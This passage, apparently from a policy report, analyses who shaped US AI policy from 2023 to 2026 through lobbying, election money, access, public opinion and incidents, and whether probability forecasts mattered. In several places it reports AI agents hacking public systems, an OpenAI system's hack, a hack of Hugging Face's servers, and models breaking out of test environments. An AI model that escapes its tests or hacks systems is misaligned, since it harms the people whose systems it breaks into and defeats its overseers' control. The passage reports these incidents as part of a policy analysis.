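In all these fields, critics could do more with an estimate when they could see how it was made. This openness did not guarantee that they would win, and it helped industries at least as often as the public, as with the mistaken exposures in the benzene report. A government can also change the method. POGO, a watchdog group, reports in *Trump Administration Deregulatory Push Risks Corporate Capture* that in February 2025 the White House withdrew the 2023 guidance on cost-benefit analysis and restored the 2003 version. Under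 the 2003 guidance, agencies discount future benefits at 3% and 7% a year, where the 2023 guidance used 2%. A benefit worth $1 billion in 50 years is worth about $370 million today at 2%, $230 million at 3% and $34 million at 7%. Whoever picks the rate can therefore decide whether a rule against a distant danger passes, without making any claim about the danger. But the rate is public, so opponents know what to challenge.

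Rival estimates mattered most when the people who made them had some power. The railways and the Bureau of Reclamation could force the Corps to defend its figures, but the staff experts in Georgia could not prevail against the commissioners who made the decision. In the benzene case, OSHA offered no estimate of its own, so the Court had only the industry's.

Checking the numbers later had the most effect where results came quickly and mistakes cost someone money. Within a year or two of data centres' requests for power, ERCOT could measure how much they used, and AEP Ohio's customers withdrew requests once they faced a bill for unused power. Leukaemia can take decades to appear, so witnesses in the benzene case were unlikely to suffer for a bad estimate. Very few people checked whether dams had produced the benefits their supporters promised.

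Who could take part in the argument depended on money. A citizens' group can read a published study for free, but commissioning a rival one is expensive. The Chehalis authority's $480,000 budget was for just one stage of one project. In the benzene case both sides were well funded, because trade unions paid lawyers to defend the rule. Nobody knows how many rules had no such defenders.

It also mattered who had to supply the number, because the requirement restrained whoever had to meet it. The 1936 act required the number from people who wanted federal money for a dam. The 1980 benzene decision required it from the agency that wanted to protect workers, and companies could keep the old limit by pointing out that the evidence was incomplete. Industries have often demanded evidence for this purpose. AEP Ohio put the burden on the companies whose claims it doubted, and within months the claims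 had shrunk by more than half.

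## Who holds influence over AI policy now

Hardly any AI law has yet required anyone to estimate the probability of harm, so AI policy since 2023 mostly shows who gains influence without explicit forecasts. If leaving out forecasts helps incumbents, rules would follow the largest developers' preferences. If it helps vocal advocates, policy would follow waves of public attention. If stated forecasts give power to forecasters, policy would change after a prominent estimate appears. The record is short, and the largest developers often disagree with one another, so a decision can fit more than one of these predictions.

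AI policy in 2023 mostly followed public attention. The public discovered ChatGPT in late 2022, and in May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which gave no probability. By November, the White House had obtained voluntary safety promises from leading AI companies, President Biden had ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, and Britain had hosted the Bletchley summit. Advocates had quickly got their concerns onto the agenda, but Donald Trump revoked Biden's order, the part that bound the companies, on the day he returned to office in January 2025.

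### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, 61% more than in the same months of 2025, according to Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026). They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any big technology company (Gold, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*, 2026). The newer companies are catching up. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian report citing the Financial Times, says that Anthropic nearly tripled its spending to $3.53 million in the first half of 2026 and OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, while Google's stayed at about $6.5 million. These totals cover every subject on which a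 company lobbies, and Nvidia, which makes AI chips, has a strong interest in export rules.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) calculates that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and "dark money" groups before the midterm elections of November 2026. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates, and a dark money group does not disclose its donors. The total includes donors who fund opposing sides. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), Leading the Future, a network whose backers include Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, wants to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Anthropic has given money to a rival network, Public First, which supports candidates who favour safety rules.

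The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to an analysis by The Intercept that Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises. They spent $21.3 million of it supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a state legislator who had written New York's AI safety law and was running for Congress. Bores lost in June but said the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI."

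Industry money then did badly in the general election. Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on it by 26 October, with $34 million still in hand. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, including their biggest bet, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First, which was itself involved in the contest, called this a crushing blow to the industry's campaign against regulation.

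Some published figures make the AI super PACs' defeat in the midterms look bigger than it was. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the combined spending of crypto and AI super PACs at $250 million. About $170 million of that was crypto money, which leaves about $80 million for AI. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) reports that the side these groups backed had lost nine of the twelve competitive races decided by the next morning, at a cost of $74.7 million. But the crypto industry had spent $64 million on a single Senate race in Ohio. Democrats also won control of Congress, so the Republicans whom AI groups backed may have lost for the same reasons as other Republicans.

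For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and colleagues asked 17 experts on American AI policy how companies influence it, before most of this money arrived. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda and 13 mentioned advocacy, such as lobbying. Ten mentioned academic capture, in which companies shape research through funding, and nine mentioned companies managing the information that officials receive. The experts worried mostly that company influence would produce weak rules or none. The theory that missing forecasts help insiders concerns information, and fewer experts named information management than agenda-setting or advocacy. Their answers are impressions and don't measure how often any of these methods changes a rule.

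### California's two bills

SB 1047, which the California legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to assess risks and adopt reasonable safeguards before release, with outside auditors checking their compliance. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an "unreasonable risk" of catastrophic harm and created a new state oversight agency. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. After amendments, Anthropic concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it.

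Governor Newsom's veto message contained no probabilities. He agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" (quoted in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's 2025 analysis of SB 53). But he objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, although smaller ones might be as dangerous, and he wanted rules based on empirical evidence. The bill's "unreasonable risk" standard did not help its supporters, because nobody could say what likelihood of disaster it would tolerate. This left opponents free to describe the bill as a ban on anything a regulator disliked, while supporters described it as common sense.

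The opponents prevailed. They included most of the large developers, but also many start-ups, academics and open-model developers, so the veto does not clearly show the large developers' power.

The content of SB 53 is better evidence. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and the Office of Sen. Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* credits its recommendations to the expert group that Newsom had convened. The bill dropped its predecessor's audits before release, ban on releasing dangerous models and new agency. It requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already did voluntarily. Anthropic endorsed it. Safety advocates won new requirements for incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Nobody needed to agree on the probability of harm, because disclosure is worthwhile on almost any estimate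 of the danger. Newsom had the most influence, since he stopped the first bill and then picked the people whose advice shaped its successor.

### The fight over state laws

Many AI companies and investors want a national standard that would pre-empt, or override, state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December President Trump issued an order that threatened to withhold federal funds from states with AI laws he opposed, and Sen. Chris Murphy's office later announced a bill to repeal the order.

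Congress tried again in June 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* (2026), the consumer group Public Citizen called it "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating." That seems to overstate the industry's enthusiasm, since the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) lists industry groups among the draft's opponents, alongside civil society and labour.

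The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns that states would lose their laws before anything replaced them, because pre-emption would take effect quickly while the federal system depends on test methods, measurements and certified assessors that do not exist yet.

How much such a gap matters depends on the probability of a catastrophe. Suppose, as in the earlier worked example, that the yearly risk of a $10 trillion catastrophe is 0.5%, and that state laws remove a fiftieth of that risk. Losing those laws would then have an expected cost of $1 billion a year, or $3 billion over a three-year gap. If the yearly risk were 0.005%, the expected cost over three years would be $30 million. A legislator could compare either figure with what companies would save by following one set of rules. Instead of offering such estimates, one side warned of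 a "patchwork" and the other of a "gap".

Obernolte and Trahan collected comments for seven weeks and then introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that the bill would override state law on three specific functions instead of on AI development generally. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, supported the bill, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, praised it for avoiding a "fifty-state patchwork" in a statement from Obernolte's office. But Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safety rules, objected that the override now had no end date and would still take effect years before the federal system of auditors was ready.

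By December, Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act no longer pre-empted stronger state laws, and neither did its two rivals in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Supporters of pre-emption have lost so far, despite having the President's backing, a great deal of money and, in the summer, sponsors in both parties. This counts against the theory that rules follow the incumbents' wishes. Deadlock in Congress now leaves California's and New York's laws in force, so on this issue it benefits people who want AI rules.

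### The autumn of 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), the post had more than 110 million views by the next day. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly agreed and estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade. Fox Business' *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* also reports that he considered the risk from present models low and was worried about superintelligence built by AI systems that improve themselves.

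Politicians responded within days. Senator Bernie Sanders called on senators to meet about the danger, according to Scribner (2026) in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. On 10 September, Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, expected senators from both parties to introduce a safety bill as early as the following week. In Britain, the former minister Darren Jones cited Hubinger's comments in a letter calling for an international AI treaty, according to the radio station Gaydio.

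Policy debate did move after a prominent estimate, as critics of forecasting would expect, but there is evidence against giving the number most of the credit. Coxon's post reached an enormous audience, and the passage that Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes from it contains a warning and a date but no probability. In September 2025 Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" with AI, and no comparable rush in Congress followed. That outcome is broader than extinction, so the two figures can't be ranked, but a large number from a chief executive was evidently not enough to move lawmakers.

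The lawmakers who wrote bills mostly cited events. On 15 September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed for a vote on their bill to evaluate the likelihood of losing control of AI. They wrote that "recent incidents of rogue AI agent swarms" hacking into public systems had removed any doubt about the danger, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). They did not argue from an estimate of that likelihood. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California also cited rogue agents, along with warnings from experts and executives.

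Congress had started to respond to these incidents before anyone at Anthropic spoke up. In July, members of the House proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models after a hack by an OpenAI system (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Harford could not say why Hubinger's post in particular drew such a strong reaction, but suggested timing as a reason, since the post followed an AI-powered hack of the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

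Insiders had also organised before September. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI research. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, which would have a federal centre track how far AI systems develop their successors, as a direct response to that statement. Amodei also wrote essays on pacing the frontier, but the second came out on 30 November, too late to have prompted most of the autumn's bills.

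The probability did not persuade opponents. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering American innovation, and the House went into a six-week recess without a vote. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world "a HOAX." Five days later he proposed an "AI Force" and an AI tsar but said existing criminal and civil law could deal with bad behaviour. Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, welcomed this and pointed out that Lina Khan had taken a similar view. Lind argues that AI is a tool with different uses in defence, business and medicine, so one law for all of it makes little sense. That argument holds whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 10%, unless the danger comes from a general system rather than a particular use, as Hubinger fears.

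Stated numbers amplified people who already had standing as insiders much more than they amplified forecasters. In the same week as Hubinger's post, the Forecasting Research Institute's dashboard showed much lower odds, though for a shorter period. Jones cited Hubinger's figure instead, and journalists repeated it, although he had offered it as a personal opinion. On this evidence, insiders seem to gain more power from published probabilities than the tournament winners some people worry about.

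### The three federal bills

Three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ over who does the checking and what happens before release:

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
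|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan (Democrat) | Schiff (Democrat) | Jacobs and Beyer (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) |
| Who tests models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval required | Models must meet government standards |

Hashim and colleagues describe no duty in any of the three to state how likely a disaster is. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also gave no probability when they announced it. Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems", and Don Beyer cited recent incidents and a growing number of warnings from experts, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

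Officials would still have to judge likelihoods under each bill. The SAFE AI Act would let the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, limit how fast a company's models may improve. An official who picks a limit has to believe that faster progress is too dangerous and slower progress is safe enough. If the official need not publish the reasoning, neither a company that thinks the limit is arbitrary nor a campaigner who thinks it is reckless has an estimate to challenge. But the company still has lawyers and data about its own models.

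The same bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Liability doesn't require an official forecast because courts decide after the harm. But if developers want insurance against such claims, private underwriters would have to estimate the probabilities that the legislature left out in order to price the coverage. They would have no obligation to show those estimates to anyone except their customers.

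The drafts are much closer to what safety advocates wanted than anything in Congress a year earlier, but none of them is law, so developers who oppose any federal law have what they want for now. Only one of the drafts has a Republican sponsor, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

### What each group has gained

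Incumbent AI companies can still release models by default in most places, and California modeled its law on their practices. Their chief executives can get a bill introduced by signing a statement. But the companies have failed to override state laws and did poorly in the midterms. They also support conflicting policies, sometimes within one company. Greg Brockman of OpenAI funds a network that fights state AI rules, while he and Sam Altman have called for standards to keep people in control of AI. Lobbyists can cite whichever position suits their audience, and an official forecast would not prevent that.

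Smaller developers have gained exemptions more than influence. The June draft counted a company as a frontier developer only if its revenue exceeded $50 million, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July FRONTIER Act narrowed that exemption by requiring some reports from any developer that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Heavier duties, such as a yearly audit, would apply only to developers with at least $50 million in revenue that had also spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. In September two members of the House founded an Innovators Caucus for small AI businesses. Developers who release models for anyone to download have more to fear from the MONITOR Act, because they cannot recall a model if the government changes its mind after approving it, and a regulator may therefore be slow to approve one.

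Advocates have gained control of much of the agenda. They got the override of state laws narrowed within seven weeks and then removed, and the autumn's warnings revived stalled bills. They have not yet won a federal statute. The safety movement's most effective messengers are company insiders, so it is vulnerable if companies stop letting staff speak freely.

Officials in the executive branch have gained more influence than anyone in Congress. The White House has a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to new models. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, offline, and let Mythos return in limited form after Anthropic added safeguards. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise what the administration already does. So the federal government has something close to a licensing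 system without a licensing law, even though the administration is hostile to AI legislation. The officials who run this system have considerable discretion and no statutory duty to publish how likely they think a disaster is.

Evaluators, the organisations that test and audit models, may have the best prospects. The FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts would both create demand for them, and a White House body called the SI Force has told developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. Endorsements of the July FRONTIER Act on Capitol Releases included praise for "a competitive market of independent verifiers." Outside checks may well be useful, as the endorsers suggest, but verifiers have a commercial interest in them. The SAFE AI Act, however, would give much of the work to government staff. Under some versions of these schemes, developers will presumably choose and pay their own auditors,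 and lenient auditors will then find customers more easily than strict ones.

The public's worries now get more attention, but the public has little say over details. Hashim and colleagues cite a poll by their publication, Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown of AI. Beyer asked experts, safety leaders and the relevant committees for comments on the SAFE AI Act. Voters have no basis for judging how much safer the bill would make anyone, because no sponsor has estimated *r*, the share of the risk it would remove.

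### Money, access, opinion and incidents

Officials published no probability of AI catastrophe in any of these cases, but the outcomes varied widely. Newsom vetoed one bill and signed another. Pre-emption looked likely in June but was gone from the main bills by December. The lack of published forecasts cannot explain why the outcomes differed, because it was the same in every case, although it may have pushed them all in the same direction. Four other explanations do vary from case to case.

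Money could explain the veto of SB 1047, which well-funded companies opposed, and possibly Bores's defeat, but it explains the other outcomes poorly. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation", which ignores Anthropic's donations and Public First. Donors on the other side have given much less in total, but they did not need to match the industry to beat it on pre-emption. The effect of lobbying on a bill's wording is harder to see, since nobody outside the negotiations knows which clauses the bill would otherwise have contained.

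Access explains the content of rules better than money does. Three scholars with access to the Governor shaped SB 53, and the groups that commented on the Great American AI Act changed its successor. This is consistent with Wei and colleagues' interviews, in which most experts named agenda-setting first. Access would also weaken any benefit from published forecasts, because people with access can tell policymakers which forecasts deserve attention.

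Public opinion probably did most to stop pre-emption. The skill of a few campaigners can hardly explain a 99 to 1 vote, and the super PACs would not have changed tactics in the autumn if they had thought AI companies were popular. But public opinion is a poor guide to which safety rule is best, because a voter angry about electricity bills or lost jobs can support a slowdown without holding any view about extinction.

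Incidents best fit the timing of policy activity in 2026. The shutdown bill, the Hawley and Blumenthal letter and the SAFE AI Act all relied on hacks that AI systems had carried out. The 2023 wave of attention followed no comparable disaster, so policy can move without an incident, but in 2026 the hacks gave lawmakers a reason to act that did not depend on anyone's forecast. Relying on incidents introduces its own bias, as it did with the American Legion illness in 1976. The hacks are good evidence that AI agents can break into computers but weaker evidence of the danger Hubinger described, which he expects from systems that do not exist yet.
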